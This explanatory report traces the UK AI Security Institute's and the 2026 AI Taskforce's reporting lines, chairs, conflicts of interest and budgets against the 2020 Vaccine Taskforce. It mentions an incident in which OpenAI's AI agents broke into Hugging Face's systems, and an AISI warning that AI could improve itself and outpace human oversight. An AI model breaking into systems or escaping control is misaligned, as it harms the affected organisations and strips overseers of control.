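Once the taskforce became AISI, it was formally an ordinary part of DSIT. The AI Security Institute's website described it as a directorate of the ministry, meaning a division under a director. Directors normally report to a director-general, who reports to the permanent secretary. On an organisation chart, AISI's director was therefore two levels below the permanent secretary, in the chain that a direct line to the Prime Minister is supposed to bypass.

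Under Sunak this hardly mattered. He had announced the institute himself, Hogarth remained its chair, and AI safety was one of the things Sunak wanted to be remembered for. DSIT gave practical reasons for keeping the institute in government. Companies' own safety research had no common standard, and tests that touched on national security required secret knowledge that only governments held. These are reasons for an institute to be close to the security agencies, but not necessarily to the Prime Minister.

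After Keir Starmer took office in July 2024, his Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, became the minister who spoke publicly for the institute. He announced its new name and changed its remit, and in his letter to Chi Onwurah he promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about its work. Ordinary accountability was working as intended, with a minister explaining the institute to the committee that examined his department.

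In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, warned businesses in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new AI models were becoming able to find software weaknesses, which had previously taken rare expertise. The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, did not sign it. He also had other sources of advice on AI. A letter from a select committee chair, published by UK Parliament, refers to Matt Clifford as a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister.

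None of this proves that AISI lost its access to Downing Street. A Prime Minister can ask for a private briefing, and signatures on public letters are only a rough guide to who speaks to whom. But an institute that reaches the Prime Minister through a Secretary of State depends on that person's interest and standing in the Cabinet, and AISI answered to at least two Technology Secretaries under Starmer.

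### The reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham became Prime Minister in the week of 20 July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation, expected him to have difficulty balancing the major reform he had promised against a more dangerous international situation. On Wednesday 22 July the government broke up DSIT, moving AISI to the Cabinet Office and other parts of the ministry's work elsewhere, including to DBIST. On Friday it announced the 2026 AI Taskforce.

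The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now held posts in both the Cabinet Office and DBIST and gained the right to attend Cabinet, the weekly meeting of senior ministers. Burnham later admitted that he had needed persuading and hadn't been sure the change was necessary, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. By November he was "extremely relieved" to have made it, and he credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of the subject.

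In its announcement the UK government named four people with some authority over the new unit:

- Lord Vallance chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister.
- Narayan leads it.
- The unit reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, who is the country's most senior civil servant.
- Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, is the minister with whom it is based, in the OPMC.

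The fifth person is Ilott, who ran the 2023 AI taskforce under Hogarth and now heads the new unit's staff. Narayan both leads the unit and receives its reports, an odd arrangement that may cause no trouble if he and Vallance get on. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* described the unit as reporting to Downing Street in one paragraph and to Romeo and Narayan in another. Both descriptions are defensible, since the first fits the chair and the second fits the staff.

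In its reporting lines, the 2026 design is closer to the VTF than the 2023 design was. The chair again has a personal line to the Prime Minister, and the unit again has a separate formal chain. But the VTF's chain ended in a ministry that could sign vaccine contracts itself, while the 2026 AI Taskforce's ends in the centre of government, which runs few public services. If the taskforce wants hospitals or schools to use AI, it needs the health and education ministries to act.

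Callum Coleman and Ed Lawrence proposed a remedy for this difficulty in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. Coleman works on innovation policy at the University of Oxford, and Lawrence is a former political adviser at the Treasury. They wanted the unit to have powers of direction, the right to give orders to ministries that hold back British progress in AI. It could use these powers on the energy and housing ministries, for instance, to get data centres connected to the electricity grid sooner. They also wanted it to set objectives for the Foreign Office to pursue in international negotiations on AI. They expected friction between ministries and thought it would be healthy.

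They argue partly from precedent, attributing the VTF's success to "sweeping powers" across several ministries. This overstates the VTF's powers. The National Audit Office described a unit that acted on behalf of one ministry, obtained other ministries' agreement through a panel, and left vaccinations to the health ministry and the NHS. Powers to direct other ministries would go beyond what Bingham had, so the case for them would have to rest on the needs of AI policy. The government has not announced that it will grant them.

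The government's account is less reliable on Vallance himself. In the announcement it described him as "best known for his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" during the pandemic, and credited him with "delivering the UK's vaccination programme". Histories of the pandemic usually credit him with the idea for the VTF, and he helped to lead it in its first weeks. But Bingham chaired it while it chose the vaccines and negotiated for them, and she was the one who reported to Johnson. The NHS in England and the separate governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were responsible for the vaccinations themselves.

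The exaggeration matters because the government was using the VTF to justify its new unit. Bingham came to the VTF from outside government, whereas Vallance came to the AI Taskforce after serving as science minister in the ministry that Burnham had just abolished. On the same day, he also became chair of a plan to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge.

| Body | Route to the Prime Minister | Formal home | Answers to Parliament |
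|---|---|---|---|
| VTF in 2020 | Chair reports directly | BEIS | BEIS ministers |
| 2023 AI taskforce | Chair reports directly, and also to the Technology Secretary | DSIT | DSIT ministers |
| AISI, November 2023 to July 2026 | Mainly through the Technology Secretary, judging by public announcements | DSIT | DSIT ministers |
| AISI since July 2026 | Mainly through the AI Minister, with some direct briefing | Cabinet Office and OPMC | AI Minister |
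| 2026 AI Taskforce | Chair reports directly | OPMC | AI Minister |

Committees of MPs had to adjust to the new arrangements. On 4 September a select committee chair sent Narayan questions about a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The chair asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough.

Three days later the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI took almost two months to confirm the request and then offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting. He demanded a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan. The delay covered the summer break and the weeks in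 which AISI was changing ministries, so it may just have been disorganisation. It is still a small example of how a parliamentary committee can lose access when the ministry it used to deal with disappears.

### Testing and adoption in one office

AISI now sits in the same office as the AI Taskforce, whose job is to get AI into use. AISI might find that a model is dangerous just when the Taskforce wants ministries to buy it, or wants the company that makes it to build a data centre in Britain. Both would then need to persuade the same Prime Minister, and only the Taskforce's chair has a published right to report to him. The UK government's July announcement mentioned AISI in one sentence, which said that it was moving. The government did not explain how it would protect the institute's judgement.

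The closeness has some precedent. The original taskforce had both jobs in April 2023, and from November 2023 until July 2026 AISI and the teams promoting AI were both inside DSIT. There, however, both answered to the Technology Secretary, and neither had a chair whose published terms gave him a direct line to the Prime Minister to promote AI.

Coleman and Lawrence think Ilott's appointment should help the Taskforce and AISI work together, because he was one of the institute's founding directors. They call AISI's expertise Britain's main strategic leverage and want the Taskforce to use it to secure long-term access to advanced AI. For example, AISI could lead work on how to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to slow AI development.

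That plan has a lot to recommend it, but it also makes the risk easier to see. If the government is using AISI's expertise to bargain with companies or with Washington, someone in the same office will sometimes wish that a test result had been different or had come a month later. Jade Leung, who is both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, could help by taking AISI's warnings into the Taskforce's discussions. She could also come under pressure in both jobs at once.

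The best evidence so far that the move has not muffled AISI came at the end of November, when the institute's directors gave the Prime Minister an alarming assessment and he published it.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. The four-page letter from de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, is dated the next day. On Monday Burnham told the Liaison Committee that it had arrived "yesterday", and read out two passages. According to the transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They did not know whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that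 AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They warned that signs of AI improving itself might become available only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which cites Politico.

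Burnham put it more strongly than the directors, who had hedged. Reuters attributes to their letter the statement that the prospect of AI improving itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript shows that this was Burnham's own comment after he finished reading the passage.

AISI got a warning to the Prime Minister over a weekend, and he repeated it in public the next day. A directorate would normally have to use a much longer route. 10 Downing Street also mentioned conversations between Burnham and the institute "over recent days", so the letter was part of a longer exchange. The move to the centre of government seems to have helped, although a Prime Minister who was worried about AI could have called the institute when it was in DSIT.

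It is harder to tell who started the exchange. Downing Street published its announcement at 3.14 that afternoon and the letter ten minutes later, so officials had clearly prepared. Burnham said he had taken considerable advice before speaking, and that conversations had been under way as part of his preparations for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous Friday, which he believed AI tools had made possible, gave him another reason to speak. An uninvited letter from AISI telling the Prime Minister something he didn't want to hear would be stronger evidence of access than one that supported a speech he was about to make.

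AISI also competed with others for the Prime Minister's attention. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces Byrne's question about the government's conversations with AI companies. Burnham replied that his intervention had come from AISI, from talking to leading figures in the companies, including Anthropic, and from talking to other leaders. He called Amodei and Hassabis the day before the date on AISI's letter. Some of the companies were themselves calling for intervention, so on this occasion the institute and the firms it tests were pushing in a similar direction, but the Prime Minister may one day have to choose between them.

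Access to the Prime Minister does not guarantee access to the models either. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security, but he had no legal power to make the company hand over the model.

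Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he was setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, and 10 Downing Street confirmed that he would chair it. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so a dispute between the people promoting AI and the people testing it could now go to a regular meeting chaired by the Prime Minister. AISI's directors are officials and would normally attend only by invitation, so Narayan would usually have to make their case.

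## A chair recruited from outside government

In 2020 and again in 2023, the government chose a venture capitalist to chair a taskforce and report directly to the Prime Minister. Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, had made her career in biotechnology, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI taskforce, had made his in software. Both had invested other people's money in young companies, knowing that many would fail, but neither had run a government programme before.

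| | Kate Bingham | Ian Hogarth |
|---|---|---|
| Chaired | VTF | 2023 AI taskforce, then AISI |
| Chosen by | Prime Minister | Technology Secretary |
| Open competition | No | No |
| Started | May 2020 | June 2023 |
| Left | End of 2020 | Last published term ended on 9 December 2025 |

### Two appointments

By May 2020 Bingham had been investing in biotechnology for almost thirty years. She had studied biochemistry at Oxford and business at Harvard, and had worked for the American drug company Vertex before joining the firm now called SV Health Investors in 1991. Her job there was to judge which experimental medicines were worth paying for, and the VTF needed someone to make the same judgement about vaccines. She took no pay and stayed about seven months. In October she volunteered for a trial of a vaccine made by Novavax, one of the VTF's suppliers.

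Hogarth studied artificial intelligence at Cambridge and co-founded Songkick, a service for finding concerts, according to The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government's AI taskforce*. He later co-founded Plural, a venture capital firm that backs experienced founders it calls "the unemployables". He had reportedly invested in more than 40 start-ups through the firm, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* He had also co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018.

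In April 2023, days before the government announced the taskforce, the Financial Times published Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that a few companies were racing to build systems they did not know how to control, and that governments should intervene. Two months later he was chairing the taskforce, which would test those companies' models.

Hogarth reported to both Rishi Sunak and the Technology Secretary, but the Technology Secretary formally appointed him. DSIT calls him a "ministerial direct appointee" on the cover page for its register of his interests, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). Ministers can make such appointments without an open competition, and the Commissioner for Public Appointments, who regulates competitions for many public posts, does not oversee direct appointments.

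The register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), gives his first term as eighteen months from 12 June 2023. DSIT then reappointed him for almost another year. A chair can set aside most of her other work for seven months in a pandemic, but few investors would do so for two and a half years, and Hogarth kept his job at Plural.

### What the chairs decided

Bingham set the VTF's strategy and recommended which vaccines to buy, while officials ran the programme and a panel of ministers approved the contracts. This gave her more influence than her formal powers suggest. Many of the people who understood the vaccine companies were advising her, so ministers could reject a recommendation but had few ways of producing a better one. Since the panel approved every contract, either her recommendations usually decided the outcome or officials had removed the doubtful ones before ministers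 saw them.

The government never described Hogarth's powers as exactly as it had those of the Vaccine Taskforce's chair. He spoke for the AI taskforce in public, recruited its advisers and signed its first progress report, while Ollie Ilott managed the staff and DSIT's permanent secretary was accountable for the spending. By the time of that report, the taskforce had narrowed its mission to testing frontier models, which was probably the most important choice made during its short life. Hogarth attributed the mission to Sunak, so the decision may not have been his alone.

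### Why ministers wanted an outsider

The strongest reason to recruit a chair from outside government is their knowledge of the field. A minister choosing between vaccine developers in 2020 had to judge companies that had never sold a vaccine, and a career civil servant would have had to learn how to do it. Bingham already knew the industry and was known to its executives. Hogarth knew many of the people building AI models and had been reading and summarising their research for years.

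Ian Hogarth's contacts probably mattered less than Kate Bingham's. AI companies had already promised the taskforce access to their models when the government announced his appointment, so he is very unlikely to have secured that promise as chair. He may still have helped to put it into practice.

A venture capitalist also has a different attitude to losing money. At the 5 to 10 per cent chance of success that the VTF gave each candidate, buying one vaccine would probably have wasted the money. With seven candidates, the probability that at least one would work rises to between 30 and 52 per cent if their chances were independent. They were not fully independent, since several vaccines used the same part of the virus, but the use of different technologies reduced the risk that they would all fail together. Someone who thinks about the whole portfolio will accept six failures for one success,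 which may be harder for an official who expects to explain each failure to a parliamentary committee.

Coleman and Lawrence say this "venture capital culture" was one of the main reasons the VTF succeeded, and they want the 2026 AI Taskforce to be equally free to make bets that fail. It is hard to tell how much of the culture came from Bingham. Ministers still had to approve the purchases, and in 2020 the harm from having no vaccine was so great that almost any chair could have made the case for over-ordering. Hogarth did not have to make comparable bets, because his unit's work was mostly hiring people and running tests.

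He did bring a reputation that could attract recruits. On the day of his announcement, he appealed on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers. *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, written by someone with no connection to the taskforce, passed the appeal on to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about human extinction. The post cited his Financial Times essay and said he "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously", meaning risks to humanity's survival. This is only one post, but the forum's readers were people the taskforce wanted to hire, and they would have had less reason to trust a civil servant they had never heard of.

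Outsiders can also speak more freely, at least after they leave. In 2022 Bingham published *The Long Shot*, a book about her months at the VTF that describes political interference as well as the risks of the work. Few permanent officials would publish such a book two years after leaving a post.

### Criticism of Bingham's appointment and spending

Critics objected to how Johnson chose Bingham. In November 2020, an Economist article about the Prime Minister's spending pointed out that she had got the job without a competitive process. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Conservative MP and a Treasury minister at the time, which made the appointment look worse to people who already suspected the government of favouring its friends.

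Scientists defended her in the Financial Times that same month, before the British regulator had approved a vaccine. By then the VTF had reached agreements with its vaccine developers and helped set up clinical trials and manufacturing, and her qualifications were hard to dispute. The other defence is speed, since an open competition usually takes months and the VTF signed up its first vaccine the day after the government announced her appointment.

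In May 2020 the government chose both Bingham and Dido Harding without an open competition. Harding, a business executive and Conservative peer, was to run NHS Test and Trace, the English contact-tracing service. In 2021 the Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that the service could not show it had made a measurable difference to the course of the pandemic. Harding's job was different and arguably harder, so the comparison doesn't prove much about either woman, but it is a reason to doubt that direct appointment reliably finds someone as well suited as Bingham was.

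The dispute about money began on 7 November 2020, when The Sunday Times reported from leaked documents that Bingham had spent £670,000 on eight full-time consultants from Admiral Associates, a London public relations agency. Critics asked why the VTF needed its own publicity team when the government already employed many press officers.

Johnson replied in his memoir, *Unleashed* (2024), that the criticism was unjustified because Bingham was trying to find out what the public thought about vaccines, which would be crucial once the vaccinations began. Bingham said in her book that the VTF needed health communication specialists to launch a national registry of volunteers for vaccine trials, and that BEIS had arranged the contract. Hundreds of thousands of people eventually joined the registry.

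Both replies come from people defending their own record. They explain why the VTF wanted the consultants, but do not show that £670,000 was a reasonable price. If Bingham's account is right, the newspaper's headline about a "vaccine tsar" running up a bill was unfair to her, because as chair she could ask for the work but only the department could sign the contract.

Bingham also had business interests in the industry. In January 2021, just after she left, the official register of companies listed her as a director of several biotechnology firms and of SV Health Investors. None of those firms was among the seven developers that supplied the VTF.

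### What happened to Hogarth's shares

Hogarth's conflict of interest was more direct, because he owned part of a company whose models his unit was going to test. When the UK government announced his appointment, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that were building foundation models or tools for making them safe. DSIT later published the details. The agreement took effect on 14 June 2023, four days before the announcement, and had three main parts:

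- Hogarth would not hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work.
- He would take no part in decisions to buy from companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He would not share non-public information from the job with his outside interests.

DSIT decided that four of his investments fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture (a London company working on AI safety), Lakera (which protects AI systems from attack) and Stability AI (best known for its image generator). By February 2025 he had sold his shares in the first three, as well as his stake in Faculty, a British AI consultancy that DSIT had not considered in scope. He still held shares in Stability AI but had arranged to make no personal profit from them.

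Hogarth received what his shares had been worth in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever their value on the day he sold them. Shares in private companies can take months to sell because there is no public market for them. Without the rule, he could have profited from a rise in Anthropic's value while his staff were examining its models. Anthropic's value did rise many times over while he was chair.

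Plural was harder to deal with because he kept working there. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope, and to have no direct economic interest in those companies except as a passive minority investor in a pooled fund. The exception is sensible, since an investor in a large fund cannot choose what it buys, but he might still have made a little money from an AI company that way.

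*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists his directorship of Oriole Networks, which develops faster connections for AI data centres. AISI tests models, not networking equipment, so DSIT had a fair reason to allow the directorship, even though the company stands to benefit from growth in AI. Hogarth also declared other investments to the permanent secretary, and DSIT judged them unrelated to AISI's work. The register does not name them, so the public has to trust that judgement.

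DSIT was also slow to let anyone else check, first publishing the register on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after Hogarth started. Until then, MPs and journalists had to rely mostly on the short note at the end of the June press release. There is no sign that Hogarth broke the agreement, and its terms were stricter than a promise to declare interests.

Parliament had little to do with either appointment. Select committees can question candidates for some senior public posts before ministers confirm them, but they did not do so for Bingham or Hogarth. Committees could still invite both to give evidence afterwards.

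### How officials took over the leadership

Hogarth stayed as chair when the taskforce became AISI in November 2023, but the role mattered less in a permanent organisation. Ilott, the founding director, ran the institute full time within DSIT's ordinary management. The chair could still advise the institute and represent it in public. Peter Kyle changed the institute's name and remit in February 2025. Hogarth publicly supported the change, but Kyle did not mention him in the letter explaining it to Parliament.

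In August 2025 DSIT promoted Ilott, AISI's first director, to interim director general for AI. According to his government profile, *Ollie Ilott*, he was responsible for both AI opportunities and AISI, so he became the senior official overseeing the institute. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him at AISI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted that Beaumont had worked in government since 2007 and, like many people from the intelligence world, had little online presence. Hogarth, by contrast, had already written a newspaper essay and had a public following when he became chair.

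Beaumont was an interim appointment, and in mid-2026 AISI advertised for a permanent director, whereas the government had not advertised for a chair in 2023. The advertisement, Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI*, listed a full-time post with a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete had become director and that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ.

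De Zoete is partly an outsider too. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) describes him as a tech entrepreneur who had advised the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove and then was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He founded Look After My Bills, a service that found customers cheaper energy deals. According to his government profile, *Henry De Zoete*, he was the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, when he led the work on setting up AISI and on the Bletchley summit. He returned in March 2026 as a part-time adviser at DSIT under Labour.

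Nate Burnikell had a more conventional career. UKTN wrote that he was joining AISI as chief strategy officer, but he had been there from the start. According to his profile, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later helped to run AISI's research unit as its deputy director. Before that he worked in the government's COVID-19 Taskforce, which served Downing Street and the Cabinet Office and was separate from the VTF. By the time of the November letter to Andy Burnham, AISI described both men as its directors.

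The change makes sense because an institute that has to make decisions every day for years needs full-time people who don't have to recuse themselves when certain companies are discussed. AISI also relies less on its chair for technical knowledge than the taskforce did. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

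An official has less freedom to speak in public, however. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter was blunt about the limits of current safety techniques, but according to 10 Downing Street, Burnham asked AISI to publish it. If he had wanted to keep it private, they could hardly have sent it to the Financial Times, whereas a chair with an independent career could have resigned and written another essay.

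The 2026 AI Taskforce has moved further from having an outside chair. Lord Vallance was a minister until shortly before he took over, and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ilott would run the unit.

### Whether Hogarth is still chair

It isn't clear whether Hogarth still chairs AISI. His last published term ended on 9 December 2025, and DSIT's register, last updated in February 2025, shows no later one. But AISI's website still named him as chair in June 2026.

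The website could have been out of date, since in November it still placed AISI in a ministry that no longer existed. The same page named Beaumont as interim director, so someone had revised it after he replaced Ilott in 2025, though possibly before Hogarth's term ended. Ministers more likely extended Hogarth's appointment without updating the register, but the evidence is thin.

There is even less evidence after June. The Technology Secretary had the power to appoint the chair, but The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported that Burnham dismissed the last one, Liz Kendall, on 20 July and dissolved her department. The letter of 29 November came from AISI's directors alone. The government could settle the matter by publishing the chair's name and the dates of the current term.

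On 23 September the Cabinet Office named Jade Leung as vice-chair without saying who the chair was. BusinessCloud reported that Leung had worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the taskforce as its chief technology officer in October 2023. She had also become Prime Minister Keir Starmer's adviser on AI, so AISI had a senior member of staff with access to Downing Street whether or not its chair had it.

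Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September, citing personal circumstances. She combined her new roles with a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. The announcement described her job as giving strategic advice and listed no decision-making powers. It said Burnham would appoint a new AI adviser "in due course".

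## The budget and the authority to spend it

Neither Kate Bingham nor Ian Hogarth could sign a contract for the government. Their units' speed depended on how much money ministers had set aside and how quickly others approved its use.

Public Health England normally bought a vaccine only after the regulator had approved it. The whole process took ten years or more because each stage waited for the one before. BEIS wanted a COVID-19 vaccine within 12 to 18 months, so it had to pay companies to start manufacturing while their trials were still running, and accept that it might lose the money if a trial failed. Officials call this at-risk spending, and the ordinary rules for approving spending make it slow.

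### How the VTF got its spending approved

Those rules still applied to the VTF. Every proposal needed a full business case and a formal assessment by the accounting officer, according to the National Audit Office. But BEIS, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office raised the amount that could be spent without higher approval, shortened the process and brought the people who had to agree into the same meetings.

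| | Usual BEIS rules | Rules for the VTF |
|---|---|---|
| A director-general could approve | Up to £20 million | Up to £50 million |
| A committee and the relevant ministers could approve | Up to £70 million | Up to £150 million |
| Above that limit | Committee, Treasury and relevant ministers | Committee, then the panel of four ministers |
| Cabinet Office had to approve commercial spending | Above £10 million | Above £50 million |
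| Typical time | Four weeks | Seven to nine days |

BEIS's existing approvals group served as the committee for large sums. It advised the accounting officer whether to approve a proposal, approve it with conditions, review it later or cancel it. BEIS had already used a similar fast track for Brexit projects, so its officials had some practice.

The VTF could get an answer from everyone at once, but the Treasury kept its power to refuse. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, sat on the panel that approved the largest deals. A new Investment Panel of senior officials considered the smaller ones, and its members from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office could approve spending without going back to their departments. Anything novel or contentious still needed the Treasury's approval, whatever it cost.

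The higher limits helped less than their size suggests because the vaccine contracts were all worth more than £150 million and so still went to the ministers. By 8 December 2020 the Investment Panel had met three times and considered proposals worth £165 million, while the ministers had approved contracts worth £2.9 billion. The Treasury also did not raise BEIS's limit until September, five months after the VTF started work and a month after BEIS signed its contract with AstraZeneca.

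Having its own budget probably mattered more. Richard Sykes, a former chief executive of the drug company Glaxo Wellcome, reviewed the VTF's strategy at Bingham's request. In the end-of-year report by the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020), he called it "inconceivable" that the unit could have secured its vaccines without both a ring-fenced budget, which BEIS could not use for anything else, and a dedicated panel of ministers. Sykes was not a neutral judge, since the VTF's chair had chosen him, but the government's experience with antiviral drugs supports his view. In a closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a group representing clinically vulnerable people cited a witness who said vaccines had an "almost unlimited budget". Antivirals had no overall budget. The witness had to get specific Treasury approval to buy them, and Treasury officials then questioned the clinical case.

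Calling the VTF's budget "almost unlimited" is an exaggeration. BEIS asked for £5.2 billion in June 2020, and the Treasury agreed only to spending up to the financial year 2022-23, which ruled out some longer-term plans for manufacturing. The Treasury did not approve a further £300 million that BEIS wanted for making antibody treatments. The government's later review of the VTF dates the approval of the rest to July, while the National Audit Office dates it to September.

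### What the vaccines cost

In December 2020 the National Audit Office put the expected cost of the whole vaccine effort at up to £11.7 billion:

- £6.2 billion for BEIS to buy vaccines and build up manufacturing
- £4.9 billion for the health ministry, mostly to vaccinate people in England
- up to £0.6 billion for international efforts to find and share vaccines.

BEIS's share consisted of £4.8 billion for vaccines, £566 million for antibody treatments, £519 million for manufacturing, £217 million for clinical trials and £91 million for running the VTF.

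By then BEIS had signed five contracts for up to 267 million doses, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had agreed to pay £914 million of this upfront, before the regulator had approved any vaccine, and only one contract entitled it to a full refund of its upfront payment if the vaccine failed.

In June, BEIS had expected each vaccine to cost £294 million on average, but the five contracts came to about £580 million each. By November it had cut its plan from as many as 12 vaccines to as many as nine, but the VTF's budget still rose by 17 per cent in five months, to £6.1 billion, with another £99 million for manufacturing from elsewhere in the department. An ordinary programme could expect scrutiny over such an increase. The Treasury also let BEIS move money between purposes. For example, when AstraZeneca's partnership with the University of Oxford took over manufacturing costs that BEIS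 had planned to pay, BEIS could use the money elsewhere, including on vaccine contracts.

Working this fast made the decisions harder to check. Officials started from about 190 vaccines in development around the world, cut the list to 23 and prioritised 12 for detailed checks. They did not score the candidates on a common scale, explaining to the auditors that ministers were deciding on each vaccine as information came in. That is a reasonable explanation, but without common scores it is difficult to show from the paperwork that the VTF chose the best candidates.

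The VTF then spent more slowly than its budget allowed. By the end of October 2021 it had spent £3.3 billion of the £4.6 billion available to it for the two years to March 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). Of this, £2.9 billion went on vaccines, which is coincidentally also the value of the contracts in December 2020. Meanwhile, the expected cost of all its vaccine deals, including future deliveries, had risen from £3.7 billion to £5.8 billion. The number of doses had fallen slightly, but the cost rose because more expensive vaccines made up a larger share of the order. The average price was £15.02 a dose, including VAT.

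### Why it made sense to buy vaccines that might fail

If a government buys n vaccines, each with the same independent probability p of working, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one works is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.15, buying one vaccine gives a 15 per cent chance of success, and buying seven gives 1 − 0.85^7, or about 68 per cent.

The table below gives the chance that at least one vaccine succeeds, for different numbers of vaccines and different odds for each. The figures are illustrative, because real vaccines have unequal chances and do not succeed or fail independently.

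| Vaccines bought | If each has a 5% chance | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 39% |
| 7 | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 86% |

The VTF's own estimates fell more often in the left and middle columns of this table than in the right. In slides dated 7 May 2020, Bingham (2020) put the chance of success at "no more than 15%" for vaccines that had reached clinical trials and less than 10 per cent for those that had not. She concluded that Britain needed "multiple different shots on goal". The VTF's business case put the chance at 5 to 10 per cent. One of the seven vaccines it chose, Valneva's, still had not started clinical trials in December, so 68 per cent is a generous estimate for the real portfolio.

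In June 2020 BEIS also estimated a 26 to 77 per cent chance that the whole programme would succeed, meaning that Britain would get a successful vaccine, receive it on schedule and manage to deploy it. The wide range reflects how little anyone knew. *Predicting COVID-19 vaccine success*, published by Innogen, gave somewhat better odds for the world as a whole. Its model, based on interviews with 16 experts, put the chance that a strict regulator would fully approve at least one vaccine at 50 per cent by the end of April 2021 and 85 per cent by the end of that year. But a working vaccine would be of limited use to Britain if other countries had already bought the first deliveries.

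Whether another vaccine is worth buying depends on how much it adds to the chance of success and how much a success is worth. If each vaccine has a 15 per cent chance of success, the seventh raises the chance of at least one success by just under 6 percentage points. The VTF's seven deals were expected to cost £3.7 billion, or about £530 million each. At that price, the seventh vaccine is worth buying if having a working vaccine rather than none is worth more than about £9 billion.

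The UK Vaccine Taskforce used a forecast that the pandemic would cost the economy £250 billion in 2020, or £20.8 billion a month. Nine billion pounds is about two weeks of those losses. A vaccine only had to bring the recovery forward by a few weeks to cover the cost of the seventh attempt, though it would not have ended all the losses at once and some would have continued whatever the government did. BEIS estimated the programme's benefits at between £11 billion and £231 billion, excluding the wider health and social benefits.

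#### When vaccines fail together

The calculation is too optimistic if the vaccines share a weakness. In 2020 nobody had produced a vaccine against a human coronavirus, and scientists did not know whether the body could build lasting immunity to this one. If it couldn't, all seven vaccines might have failed for the same reason. Bingham wrote in The Lancet in October 2020 that "many, and possibly all, of these vaccines could fail", as Scroll.in reported.

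Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a shared problem defeats every vaccine, and that each vaccine otherwise has a 30 per cent chance of working. Each still has a 15 per cent chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one of the seven works falls from 68 to 46 per cent. Buying more would help little, because no number of vaccines could raise that chance above 50 per cent. If the vaccines were so alike that they all succeeded or all failed, the chance would be 15 per cent, the same as for a single vaccine.

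The VTF could not remove a risk that came from the virus itself, but it avoided depending on one technology by buying seven vaccines that used four different methods. Those using mRNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making part of the virus, were among the fastest to develop, but regulators had never approved a vaccine of that kind. In slides from October 2020, the VTF noted that nobody had long-term safety data for the most advanced types. It therefore also bought vaccines based on older methods, which it expected to arrive later.

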